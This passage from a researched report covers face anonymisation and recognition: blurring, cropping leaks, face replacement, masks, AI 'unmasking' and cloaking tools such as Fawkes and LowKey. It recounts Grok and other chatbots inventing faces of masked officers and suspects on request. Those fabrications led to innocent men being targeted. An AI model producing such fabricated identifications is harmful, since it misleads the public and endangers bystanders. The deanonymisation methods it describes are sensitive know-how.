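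Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta could not reverse pixelation because their program looks only for a picture that fits the average color of each block. Todt and colleagues could partly reverse it because their network was also trained on faces, so it can fill in likely details, much as other programs invent the part of a face behind a mask. Those details may be wrong, and a sharpened face looks convincing even when it resembles someone else. A searcher who uploads it to a face search engine may get a stranger's name. For photos with eye bars, Todt and colleagues got better results by comparing the edited photos directly than by filling in the missing eyes.

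One of the broken methods replaces a set share of the pixels, such as half, with grey. It came with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but the guarantee only concerns pictures that differ in a single pixel, so it doesn't protect the identity of the person shown. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network could fill the gaps and recover nearly all of the accuracy. The k-Same guarantee is more useful because it limits how often anyone can pick the right person.

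### When the original stays in the file

An edited picture can look safe while its file still contains some of what was removed. In March 2023, researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. When a user cropped a screenshot, the editor wrote the smaller picture over the beginning of the old file and left the rest of the old data in place. Picture viewers stopped at the end of the new picture, so the user saw nothing wrong, but other software could often rebuild part of what had been cropped out. Microsoft's Snipping Tool for Windows 11 had a similar flaw.

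Cropped-out data could be recovered in these cases because the software had never deleted it from the file. The risk from posting a screenshot depended partly on the platform. Sites that recompressed uploads incidentally removed the leftover data, while sites that passed files on unchanged exposed it. Google's fix protected new screenshots but could not repair files already online.

A solid block can fail in the same way if the editor saves it as a separate layer above the photo, or if the file still contains a small preview of the unedited photo. To avoid both problems, the user has to export the finished picture as a new file that contains only the visible pixels. A stronger blur or a bigger block would not help.

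### Putting another face in its place

Replacing a face with a generated one hides it without leaving an obvious mark. DeepPrivacy, one of the best-known programs, cuts out the face and uses a neural network to fill the hole. The network receives the surrounding picture and the positions of a few points on the body, but not the original face, so the new face reveals little about the person's identity.

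Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tested three face-replacement programs, DeepPrivacy, its successor DeepPrivacy2, and CIAGAN. Their classifier identified the right person in 3 to 9 percent of the replaced faces, depending on the program and on what the attacker knew. They also used Face++, a commercial recognition service, to compare each replacement with photos of the same person. It matched about 90 percent of unedited pairs, 3 to 9 percent of those with a DeepPrivacy2 face, and 15 to 17 percent of those with a CIAGAN face.

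Newer face-replacement programs seem to reveal less about identity. *NullFace* (2025) reports that recognition software linked only about 0.1 percent of its replaced faces to the right person. When the researchers tried to undo the replacement by applying the opposite change, the figure rose to between 0.3 and 0.4 percent. This attack was simple, and the attacker did not know all the settings. A few programs make replacement reversible on purpose, as in *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025). Some let the owner restore the face with a password, so anyone else who gets the password can too.

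Replacing a face often changes more than the person's identity. In tests by Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues, emotion-recognition software detected the same emotion before and after replacement in only 39 to 45 percent of cases. The apparent ethnic group stayed the same about half the time, and the apparent sex roughly 80 percent of the time. Some of these differences may be software errors.

Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, attribute part of the problem to the points that guide DeepPrivacy, of which there are only seven, at the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders. None marks the mouth, so the network has little information about whether the person was smiling. Celona and colleagues instead use 68 points spread across the whole face.

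They also restore the lighting. Their program splits each picture into the colour of the skin, A, and the light and shadow falling on it, S. It then combines the skin of the generated face with the shadows of the original:

I = A(generated) × S(original).

A final step matches the average and spread of the colours to those of the original skin. In its developers' tests, the method preserved expression, lighting and skin tone better than earlier programs did. It also copies more from the original into the new picture. The 68 points record some of the face's shape, which could help an attacker who trains a network on such replacements.

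Researchers rarely test these programs in the same way, so it is hard to say which is best. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers in *How Private is Private?* and found that these used over 60 photo collections and 20 measures of success. Their proposed common test uses about 100,000 pictures of 2,069 people and measures privacy, picture quality and three kinds of usefulness, from visible features such as age to the pulse, which software can read from tiny colour changes in videos of skin.

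Their overall score is a harmonic mean, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. With equal weights, a program that scores 0.9 on four measures and 0.05 on privacy gets about 0.20, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary average. But the privacy score compares each edited face with its original, using recognition models trained on ordinary faces. The eye bar in Newton and colleagues' experiment also did well in that kind of comparison, but it failed completely once the attacker edited the gallery too.

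Replacing a face can also lead viewers to misidentify a stranger. The generated person does not exist, so every match a face search engine returns is false. A viewer who doesn't realise the face was replaced may take one of those matches for the person in the photo. With a black block, viewers can see that there is no face to search for.

### What a solid block protects, and from whom

Covering the whole face with a block of one colour defeats parrot recognition, in which software compares a masked face with other faces masked the same way, because every blocked face looks identical. No future software can change this, provided that the block is completely opaque and the file doesn't contain the original face underneath. A blurred photo that stays online may become identifiable as recognition improves.

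The block has to cover everything that could identify the person. A bar over the eyes leaves the nose, mouth and jaw visible, and a block over the face alone may leave an unusual ear or haircut. It also leaves clues elsewhere in the picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is hidden but whose shirt still shows a team and a number. Oh and colleagues' system recognised most people at the same event from their clothes and surroundings alone.

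Blurring or pixelating a face may not hide it from people who know the person. McPherson and colleagues describe an experiment by Lander and colleagues in which viewers recognised some famous people despite blur or pixelation, and did better with moving clips than with still pictures, so a blurred video may protect less than a blurred photo. *Face Recognition by Humans*, a 2006 review by Sinha and colleagues, reports that viewers recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces at a resolution of 7 by 10 pixels.

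In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues tested whether knowing someone personally helps people recognise them in poor security footage. Students who knew the university lecturers in the footage recognised them very well, while other students and even experienced police officers did badly. Hiding the lecturers' heads hurt recognition much more than hiding their bodies or the way they walked, which suggests that the students used the faces despite the poor quality.

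Nobody seems to have tested acquaintances and a current recognition program on the same blurred photos, so it is unclear how often people can identify someone when software can't. Acquaintances have knowledge that a face search lacks. A colleague looking at the blurred meet-up photo may know who collects keyboards, who was away that weekend and who owns a green coat. A solid block would also hide the face from that colleague, but the coat would still be visible.

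## Does covering the face defeat recognition, and can AI see behind a mask?

A medical mask hides the mouth, chin and most of the nose, but the best recognition software can usually confirm that a masked face and an unmasked portrait show the same person. Finding that person among millions of strangers is much harder. AI image generators can replace the mask with a convincing lower face, but that part of the image is invented unless the model was trained on or given photos of the person's uncovered face.

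### What a mask, sunglasses or a balaclava hides

*Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (Santos, Santiago and Marques, 2026) measured how much recognition software relies on the eyes, nose and mouth. Each feature was covered with a rectangle in celebrity portraits, and the embedding of each edited photo was compared with that of the original. Covering the eyes lowered the similarity most, and covering the mouth lowered it least. Only the eye rectangle included an extra margin, so its size may explain part of the difference.

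A medical mask leaves the area around the eyes visible, which is the most useful region for recognition. Sunglasses hide that area but leave the nose, mouth and jaw visible. A balaclava usually shows the eyes and sometimes the mouth, but it also hides the hair, ears and outline of the head. Someone who wears sunglasses with a medical mask shows little more than a forehead and ears. The large public tests cover only medical masks, so there are no comparable figures for the other coverings.

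### NIST's digital masks

When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST needed to know whether they would stop border gates and similar systems from working. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The algorithms compared unmasked portraits from applications for US immigration benefits with photos of travellers at the border, on which NIST's software had drawn masks of different shapes, colours and heights. The test used 6.2 million images of 1 million people.

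NIST tested only verification, and set the thresholds to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons. The most accurate algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3 percent of people without masks, and about 5 percent of people wearing the largest mask, which covered about 70 percent of the face. Some algorithms that did well on bare faces failed to recognise between 20 and 50 percent of people in masks.

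Later that year, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March 2020. The median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25 percent lower than before, and a few developers had cut their rates to a tenth of what they had been. The best algorithms missed 2.4 to 5 percent of masked faces, about the same share as the best had missed on unmasked faces in mid-2017, roughly three years earlier. Other algorithms that did well on unmasked faces still missed 10 to 40 percent of masked ones.

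The height of the mask made a large difference. The table shows how many times more often the median algorithm missed a masked face than a bare one.

| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms from mid-March 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Typical height on the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

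Masks as wide as the face caused more misses than rounder ones. Black masks caused more misses than light blue ones with most of the older algorithms, and NIST did not know why.

A mask on the probe alone usually made false matches slightly rarer, and did not make them more common. But when both photos showed masks, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. They had probably learned to treat the mask as part of the face, so two strangers in masks looked alike. The web holds many photos of people in masks, so a search with a masked probe could return photos of masked strangers.

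Ngan and colleagues describe a way around this problem, in which the software first checks for a mask and, if it finds one, compares only the region around the eyes. *MGFace* (2026) describes a similar, newer program that re-ranks the candidates for a masked face by comparing patches of the upper face. Its developers warn that it may work less well with sunglasses, since it relies on the upper face being visible.

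Each of NIST's digital masks was a single colour and fitted the face neatly. Real masks can slip or have patterns, and a very dark or bright one can make the camera expose the eyes badly. Someone pointed out to NIST that a person who always wears the same patterned mask may be easier to recognise. On an anonymous account, such a mask could link photos just as an unusual desk could.

### Recognition from the eyes alone

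In *Leveraging Large-Scale Face Datasets for Deep Periocular Recognition via Ocular Cropping*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on about 1.9 million pictures of the area around the eye, called the periocular region. Earlier studies had typically used a few thousand. The equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) was 1 to 2 percent for selfies taken with on-screen guidance and clearly higher for uncontrolled photos.

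An equal error rate of 1 percent is low enough to support a suspicion about one person, but at the same threshold, a search through a million strangers would wrongly match about 10,000 of them.

Training on masked faces helps networks recognise people wearing masks. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026) tested networks on 100,000 pairs of masked faces and found that those designed for masks did significantly better than general ones. The specialised networks scored between about 80 and 90 percent, and one of the smallest did nearly as well as the best.

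The program in *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) searched for each masked face in a gallery of 858 people photographed without masks, rather than comparing pairs of faces. It ranked the right person first 78.0 percent of the time and in the top five 96.0 percent of the time. Everyone in the masked photos was also in the gallery.

### From one portrait to a web-sized gallery

NIST tested masks on photos of cooperative people who were mostly looking at the camera, and compared them with good reference portraits. Photos on social media are often worse, and NIST did not test masks on such photos or in searches of a whole gallery.

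A larger gallery makes it harder to identify a masked person. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises research on bare faces in galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. Each time the gallery grew by the same factor, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. A mask usually lowers the true match's score, so a lookalike is more likely to outrank the right person.

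If the accuracy of a masked search fell five percentage points with every tenfold increase in the number of people searched, a program that ranks the right person first 78 percent of the time among 858 people would do so about 48 percent of the time among 858 million. The five-point figure is only an illustration, and the real loss could be larger or smaller. Nobody seems to have published a test of masked search on web photos at that scale.

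Wearing a medical mask at the keyboard meet-up would therefore do little to protect the holder of the complaining account from a searcher who has portraits of all 40 colleagues at the branch, but it would protect them much more from a searcher who has no suspects.

### Why a generated face is a guess

Removing a mask with AI is a form of inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. The generator has learned from many photos which lower faces tend to go with which eyes, skin and head shapes. Write V for the visible part of the face and H for the hidden part. The program picks a likely hidden part,

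H′ ~ p(H | V),

which means that it draws H′ from the range of lower faces that could plausibly belong with V. The real one is somewhere in that range, but V doesn't show where.

Suppose 50 people in a gallery have upper faces that fit the photo equally well. Each has a 2 percent chance of being the right person. The generator adds a narrow chin and a thin moustache, and the search engine ranks a man with those features first. His chance of being the right person is still 2 percent, because the chin and moustache came from the generator. But the searcher now sees one strong match instead of 50 weak ones.

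The general rule, which information theorists call the data processing inequality, is

I(G; Y) ≤ I(V; Y),

where Y is the person's identity, G is the finished picture and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The finished picture cannot reveal more about who the person is than the visible part did. The rule assumes that the model has no other information about the person. If its training data included many photos of a famous face, it may recognise the eyes and fill in the rest from memory.

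Filling in the covered part of a face can still help software trained only on bare faces. Such software may handle a mask badly or fail to detect the face at all, but it can process a completed face. The useful evidence still comes from the eyes and forehead, though, and software designed for masks can compare those directly.

Santos and colleagues' program fills in covered eyes using a face embedding that the user supplies. The researchers took covered photos of three celebrities and combined each photo with each celebrity's embedding. The same photo could produce images of substantially different people, and the result came closest to the real face when the embedding belonged to the person in the photo.

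In *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared filling in the hidden part of a face with and without other photos of the same person. An ordinary generator produced faces with an average similarity of 0.326 to the real ones. The researchers' own program, which received five other photos of the person, reached 0.766, but someone who already has those photos has little need to generate another.

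### Measuring what the model gets right

Cooper and Farid (2026) tested the tools people use to unmask faces. They removed the lower half of 400 faces, cutting at the bridge of the nose, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them. They gave 80 of the same faces to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. They also collected press photos of 91 US senators in real masks and had ChatGPT and Gemini fill in the covered part. They then used ArcFace to compare each result with a real photo of the same person.

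| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two real photos of the same person | 0.71 |
| Two different people of the same sex and race | 0.04 |
| Lower half removed, completed by Gemini | 0.52 |
| Lower half removed, completed by Grok | 0.51 |
| Lower half removed, completed by ChatGPT | 0.34 |
| Senators in real masks, completed by ChatGPT | 0.41 |
| Senators in real masks, completed by Gemini | 0.37 |

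The completed faces resembled the right person far more than a random stranger would, but less than another real photo of that person would. Much of the resemblance probably came from the part of the face that was already visible. In the first test, the scores may also have been higher because the researchers compared each completed face with the same photo they had cut in half, so the lighting and head angle matched. They did not score the masked photos before completion, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance came from the eyes and how much the model added.

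Repeating the same request shows how much the invented part of the face varies. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one photo of one senator 100 times, and the similarity to the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. With Gemini it ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. The visible part of the photo was the same each time, so the differences came from the model. A searcher who generates 100 faces cannot tell which one is closest to the real face.

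The researchers also calculated how often ArcFace and a newer recognition program, AdaFace, would fail to match an unmasked senator with the real portrait.

| False matches allowed | Missed with ArcFace (%) | Missed with AdaFace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7 | 33.8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 52.3 | 44.5 |

For two real photos of the same person, the miss rate stayed below 0.01 percent at every threshold. Cooper and Farid conclude that unmasking is unsuitable for identifying people, although their figures imply that about half of the unmasked senators still matched their own portraits at the strictest threshold. Photos of these senators may have appeared many times in the models' training data, so the models would probably do worse with a private person. Even the strictest threshold would also produce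 many false matches in a web-sized gallery.

At NIST's threshold of one false match in 100,000, ArcFace missed 40.7 percent of the senators whose masks had been digitally removed, while NIST's best algorithms missed 2.4 to 5 percent of faces with the masks left on. This suggests that a searcher with good mask-aware software would do better to leave the mask in place, but the gap does not measure how much removing it reduces accuracy, because the two studies used different photos and software.

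### The campaign to name masked officers

In 2025 an activist in the Netherlands said that he and a group of volunteers had named at least 20 masked officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Ng reports in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* that the group used AI to generate a full face from video of an arrest, then looked for similar faces with search engines such as PimEyes. The activist said this worked if at least 35 percent of the face was visible.

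That figure is plausible for checking a masked face against one known portrait, since the best algorithms in NIST's tests did so with only about 30 percent of the face visible, but not for reconstructing the hidden part. In *Computer, Enhance*, an essay on a series of such cases, Farid says that AI cannot establish someone's identity when more than half of the face is hidden. A percentage is also of little use unless one knows which part is visible, because the eyes are more useful for identifying someone than the same area of forehead.

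The activist said that about 60 percent of the results were wrong, and that volunteers checked each one by another method before publishing a name. At that rate, 20 correct results would come with 30 wrong ones. If the volunteers accepted all the correct results and one in ten of the wrong ones, they would publish 23 names, including three of people who had nothing to do with the arrests. ICE did not comment on whether the published names were right, and there is no independent count.

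Supporters of the campaign argue that people who make arrests for the state should be accountable. Someone who wants to complain about an officer, or sue one, needs to know who the officer was. ICE says its officers wear masks for safety and that publishing their names puts them and their families at risk. The activist said he did not publish addresses, but acknowledged that a name is enough to find an American's personal data.

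Some people who want officers to show their faces oppose using AI to identify them. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* argues that officers should never wear masks on public duty, but that unreliable software will get innocent people hurt. Senator Gary Peters, who co-sponsored a bill to make ICE officers identify themselves clearly, also had concerns about outside groups using face recognition. Visible names or badge numbers would make officers accountable without exposing lookalikes to the same risk.

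Senator Blackburn introduced a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. Her spokesperson told Ng that the senator opposed the public's use of face recognition on ICE officers but supported its use by police. Police have used similar methods. Ng cites a 2019 Georgetown Law study that found US departments had altered photos, and even used artists' sketches, for face searches. In *Activists Are Using AI to Identify Masked ICE Agents*, Harrison Dupré points out that masked protesters have reason to worry about the same technique.

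### Wrong people, and faces that belong to nobody

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Within hours, people on X asked Grok to remove the officer's mask from stills of a bystander's video. *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter* (McCarthy and Chopra, 2026) reports dozens of posts with the resulting pictures, one of which had more than 1.3 million views. Some versions showed the man smiling, although the mask would have hidden a smile.

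A name began to circulate with the pictures. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that at least two men with that name or a similar one, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of online anger. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one of them lived in another state and resembled the generated face. He had never been to Minnesota, and he said Meta removed his personal Facebook account during this time and quickly rejected his appeal.

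Cooper and Farid say the generated picture led to the false identification, but NPR could not establish where the name came from. The name may have come from a face search, or somebody may have made it up and attached it to the picture. Either way, the picture gave people a face to compare with the men's photos.

News organisations then identified the officer without using his face. Officials had said that a car dragged him during an earlier operation, and a court filing about such an incident contained a name. His real face did not match the AI-generated one, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*.

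A generated face can also cast doubt on a correct identification. In September 2025, after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk, people asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's blurry photos of the suspect. PolitiFact found that Grok had produced a different person and changed the design on the suspect's shirt. When police arrested a man who did not look like the altered picture, some people took the difference as proof that he was the wrong man. *Computer, Enhance* reports that a county sheriff had also posted one of the Grok pictures, hoping to help.

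In February 2026 the FBI released doorbell camera footage of a figure in a ski mask at the home of a missing woman in Arizona. The mask hid the face completely, but a user on X asked Grok to remove it and called the result "better than nothing". Grok had almost no facial information to work with, so any resemblance to the suspect would have been luck.

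## Can invisible changes to a photo stop face recognition?

Cloaking changes a photo's pixels slightly so that a face recognition program computes a misleading embedding. Friends still see an ordinary portrait, whereas blurring the face would spoil the photo for them too. In laboratory tests, cloaks have worked almost perfectly against some programs, including commercial ones. But newer programs have often recognised the faces in the same photos, and users can't improve the cloak on copies that other people have already made.

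### How a cloak works

A recognition network combines thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes can add up. A very simple network might multiply each pixel by either +1 or −1 and add up the results. In a grey picture of 112 by 112 pixels, randomly changing every pixel by one brightness level typically shifts the total by about 112, because most of the changes cancel out. If every change raises the total, the shift is 12,544. Viewers wouldn't notice either set of changes, since brightness has 256 levels.

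Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a program that applies this idea to faces. It first searches a public photo collection for a target, a person whose embedding is far from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photos with a photo of the target and adjusts the pixels, 1,000 times in the experiments, to bring the two embeddings closer together. In one line, the program looks for the change δ that achieves

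min Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ.

Here x is the user's photo, x_T is the target's photo, and Φ is the network that turns a photo into an embedding. Dist is the distance between two embeddings. |δ| measures how different the altered photo looks from the original, and ρ is the largest difference the program allows. Shan and colleagues set ρ to 0.007 on a scale where identical pictures score 0.

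Users seldom know which network a searcher has, so they must compute the cloak on another one and hope it still works. Ordinary cloaks often worked poorly on other networks. Shan and colleagues got much better results by computing "robust" cloaks on networks they had trained to resist small pixel changes. These cloaks protected the user in at least 95 percent of tests on other networks.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program of the same name that moves a photo's embedding as far as possible from where it started, rather than toward a target. It does this on four networks at once, and subtracts a penalty for visible changes from the distance it maximizes.

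### Altering the gallery or the probe

Fawkes and LowKey alter photos that may end up in a gallery. The person behind the complaining account could cloak every portrait that appears under their real name, so that an ordinary photo from the keyboard meet-up no longer matches any of them.

Fawkes is designed for searchers who train a classifier on each person's photos, so that the classifier learns the wrong features for the user, whereas LowKey is designed for software that compares the probe with every gallery photo and returns the closest, without training on the people in the gallery. Cherepanova and colleagues consider the second kind of search more realistic for large systems.

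Other tools alter the probe, the photo used to search. The account holder would cloak the portrait on the keyboard forum and leave the staff page photo unchanged. The distance between two embeddings is the same whichever photo is the probe, so a cloak that separates an altered photo from an ordinary one can help on either photo.

Cloaking both a forum portrait and a staff portrait could backfire, because the two might then match each other. Fawkes moves all of a user's photos towards the same target, and a model built on some of these cloaked photos still recognises the others.

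### What the developers measured

Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on three commercial services (Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++), using photos of one team member. They uploaded 50 cloaked photos to each service and then searched with 32 uncloaked ones. When the uploaded photos had robust cloaks, none of the services recognised the person in any of the 32 photos. With ordinary cloaks, Microsoft still never recognised the person, but Amazon did in about two thirds of the photos and Face++ did in all of them.

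Cherepanova and colleagues ran a larger test with photos of 530 celebrities, 100 of whom had all their gallery photos cloaked. For the Amazon test, they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, first result (%) | Amazon, top 50 (%) | Microsoft, first result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
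| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its developers' own test, which involved one person and a tiny gallery. It would have made hardly any difference to a police investigator who looks through 50 candidates.

The changes could also be visible. Cherepanova and colleagues found that Fawkes could leave marks resembling a moustache or lines on the nose, while LowKey added spots and changed the skin's texture. When they made LowKey's changes slightly weaker, Amazon found the right person in its top 50 matches for 17.2 percent of probes. LowKey also protected large photos less well. In a small test on full-size pictures of ten people, that rate was 32.5 percent even at the strongest setting.

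### The searcher can wait

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the searcher has a lasting advantage over people who cloak their photos. Users must choose a cloak before posting a photo and cannot change it on copies others have saved. The searcher can study the cloaking program, which is usually public, or keep the photo until a better recognition model appears.

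The researchers tested this on the same celebrities. They cloaked all of one person's gallery photos, searched with ordinary photos of that person, and repeated this for 20 people. The cloaks worked against an older network called WebFace, which got 55 to 77 percent of these searches wrong, compared with 8 percent for people without cloaks.

The researchers then ran other celebrities' photos through the cloaking programs and retrained WebFace on both the original and cloaked versions. The retrained network recognised cloaked users about as well as everyone else. A separate program trained to spot cloaked photos caught 99.8 percent of them, with almost no false alarms. A searcher could use such a program to discard the cloaked photos and keep any ordinary ones. The program could also draw attention to people who are trying to hide.

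Waiting for newer networks also defeated the cloaks. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one network, WebFace, which its developers had used to compute the cloaks. Version 1.0, from April 2021, worked against several more networks but not MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. That model got 16 percent of searches wrong with LowKey, compared with about 8 percent without it.

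A later update to Fawkes does not protect photos already in circulation. One network was wrong every time when all of a person's photos had the new cloak, but only 6 percent of the time when half had the old cloak and half had the new one.

The same thing happens outside face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary pictures so that four image classifiers from 2015 or earlier never had the right label among their top five guesses. Another classifier, from late 2015, had the right label in its top five for 36 percent of the altered pictures, and one from 2020 did for 86 percent. Neither later classifier was designed to resist these particular changes.

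The face experiments were somewhat artificial because the photos were already neatly cropped, only one person used a cloak at a time, and no commercial search engine was tested. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the first result, although many searchers look at more. The argument about time does not depend on these details.

### How the developers responded

Shan and colleagues had written in 2020 that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof. They expected cloaks to improve along with recognition, and version 1.0 was one such improvement. But each improvement helps only with new photos. Cherepanova and colleagues had also warned that a specially built system might defeat LowKey, and advised users to remain careful about what they post.

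Several of Fawkes's developers later helped write *SoK*, a survey of anti-recognition tools (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021). They and their co-authors conclude that no existing tool gives strong protection against recognition systems that keep changing. They suggest looking for cloaks with mathematical guarantees, or having platforms cloak everyone's photos, including those that other people upload. Platforms could cloak far more pictures, but the problem of copied photos would remain.

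The survey divides a recognition system into five stages and sorts the tools by the stage they attack.

| Stage | What the tool does | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting photos | Blocks bulk downloads | Limits on how fast visitors can load pages | Much scraping goes undetected |
| Finding and cropping faces | Hides the face from the software or replaces it | Patterned T-shirts, DeepPrivacy | Strange clothes, or a face that friends do not know |
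| Training the network | Makes photos useless as training material | "Unlearnable" photos | One person supplies too few of the photos |
| Building the gallery | Gives the user's photos wrong embeddings | Fawkes, LowKey | Ordinary photos may already be in the gallery |
| Matching the probe | Changes the embedding of the photo being searched | Printed glasses, small pixel changes | Protects only that photo |

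Only 12 of the 30 tools in the survey had been tested against a real-world system. Seven required full knowledge of the searcher's software, which an ordinary user would not have.

Interfering with training can work well in a laboratory. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a network trained on altered photos recognised the protected people only 8 percent of the time. This method is little use against a search engine whose network was already trained on other people's faces, because such a network can compare faces that were not in its training data.

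### Old photos and compressed ones

If a search engine returns the closest gallery photo, one uncloaked picture can undo the protection. If ten cloaked portraits each score 0.1 for similarity to a new photo of the user and an old holiday picture scores 0.7, the engine returns the holiday picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo was enough to break both Fawkes and LowKey. A searcher could also use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out.

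Protection weakens more gradually against a classifier trained on all of a person's photos as the share of unaltered photos grows. In Shan and colleagues' test, Fawkes's success rate fell below 39 percent once more than 15 percent of the photos were unaltered. They could raise the rate by adding a second account under another identity, with photos of someone else altered so that their embeddings were close to those of the user's real face. The classifier then confused the two people, and protection stayed above 87 percent as long as fewer than 31 percent of the user's own photos were unaltered. For this to work, the user had to run a convincing false account, and the searcher had to collect its photos too.

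Someone who posts complaints from an anonymous account may be unable to cloak their portrait on the company website or the pictures that friends post. Wenger and colleagues cite a case in which Clearview identified someone by matching them to a single photo in its database, where they appeared only as a faint reflection in a mirror.

Compression by platforms weakens the protection less than one might expect. LowKey's changes are fairly smooth, so they may survive the loss of fine detail. After JPEG compression, Microsoft recognised 0.2 percent of probes instead of 0.1, and Amazon's top-50 figure rose from 2.4 to 3.8 percent. Shan and colleagues found that heavy compression weakened Fawkes but made ordinary photos even harder to recognise.

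### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer cloaks require less from the user. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which starts from one photo. It generates a few artificial pictures of the same person in other poses and lighting, then computes a single pattern of pixel changes that the user can add to any photo.

In their main test, the researchers searched with the altered photo. On average across six recognition networks, FaceCloak kept the right person out of first place in 85 to 88 percent of searches, depending on which network they had used to compute the pattern. The right person still appeared among the first five results in 17 to 21 percent of searches. The best earlier method kept the right person out of first place in 77 to 82 percent. Two of the six networks, ArcFace and CosFace, date from 2018, so the test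 provides little evidence about what a commercial engine can do in 2026.

Using one pattern for every photo may also give an analyst a new way to link accounts. The analyst might be able to recover the pattern by averaging many photos, as with a camera fingerprint. If someone used the same pattern on a named account and an anonymous one, the analyst could then connect the two.

Protection also depends on the type of network used for recognition. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested physical patterns, rather than photo edits, on 20 people in 1,120 photos. The patterns worked very well against convolutional networks, the older standard design, but gave mixed results against the best vision transformers. The CLIP model that resisted LowKey was also a vision transformer.

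Researchers have begun to make cloaks against vision-language models. *DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who collects someone's photos, trains such a model to associate them with a name, and then asks it about new pictures. In a test with ten people, the model identified them correctly 94 percent of the time after training on unaltered photos and 2 percent after training on altered ones. When one in five training photos was unaltered, accuracy was 51 percent. Strong JPEG compression of the altered photos raised accuracy from 2 to 24 percent, a much larger effect than LowKey's developers had found.

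Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, altered photos to try to stop models from answering questions about private matters such as income, occupation and location. This would complement edits that remove location clues. Three models answered 77 to 94 percent of such questions about ordinary photos and 14 to 25 percent about altered ones. However, changes computed for one model had little effect on the others, so a searcher could switch models. Miao and colleagues also had to compute separate changes for each model they tested. Both teams used small models that anyone can download, and their results may not apply to the much stronger commercial ones.

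### Who gains from a cloak, and for how long?

A cloak is most useful to someone who has few photos online, controls all of them, and wants to avoid automatic identification by a company that collects faces in bulk. Fawkes was designed for this situation, on the assumption that the searcher wants to track many people and will not make a special effort to find any one of them.

Someone trying to unmask an anonymous account often does make that effort. Cloaking does not protect against a colleague or former partner who compares pictures by eye, because it is designed to leave the face recognisable to people.

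No one can predict how long a cloak will last. Fawkes version 1.0 was already out of date against one published model when it was released, but a cloak might work for years against an engine that never updates its software. Deleting a cloaked photo may help if the engine has kept only the embedding, because a new model would need the photo to compute a new embedding, but the user can't check what the engine kept.

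A cloak may therefore be worth adding to a portrait that someone would have posted anyway, but it is a poor reason to post one they would otherwise have kept private. For an account that must stay anonymous for years, a solid block over the face is safer, and leaving the face out of the photo is safer still.

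## Is it legal to build a search engine from scraped faces?

Several European data protection authorities have ruled that Clearview's gallery is illegal, and Hamburg's authority considers PimEyes unlawful too. In the United States, legality depends mainly on the state, because no federal law deals specifically with face search. Both companies still sell searches. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it, while PimEyes has repeatedly changed the country where it says it is based.

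### When does a photo become biometric data?

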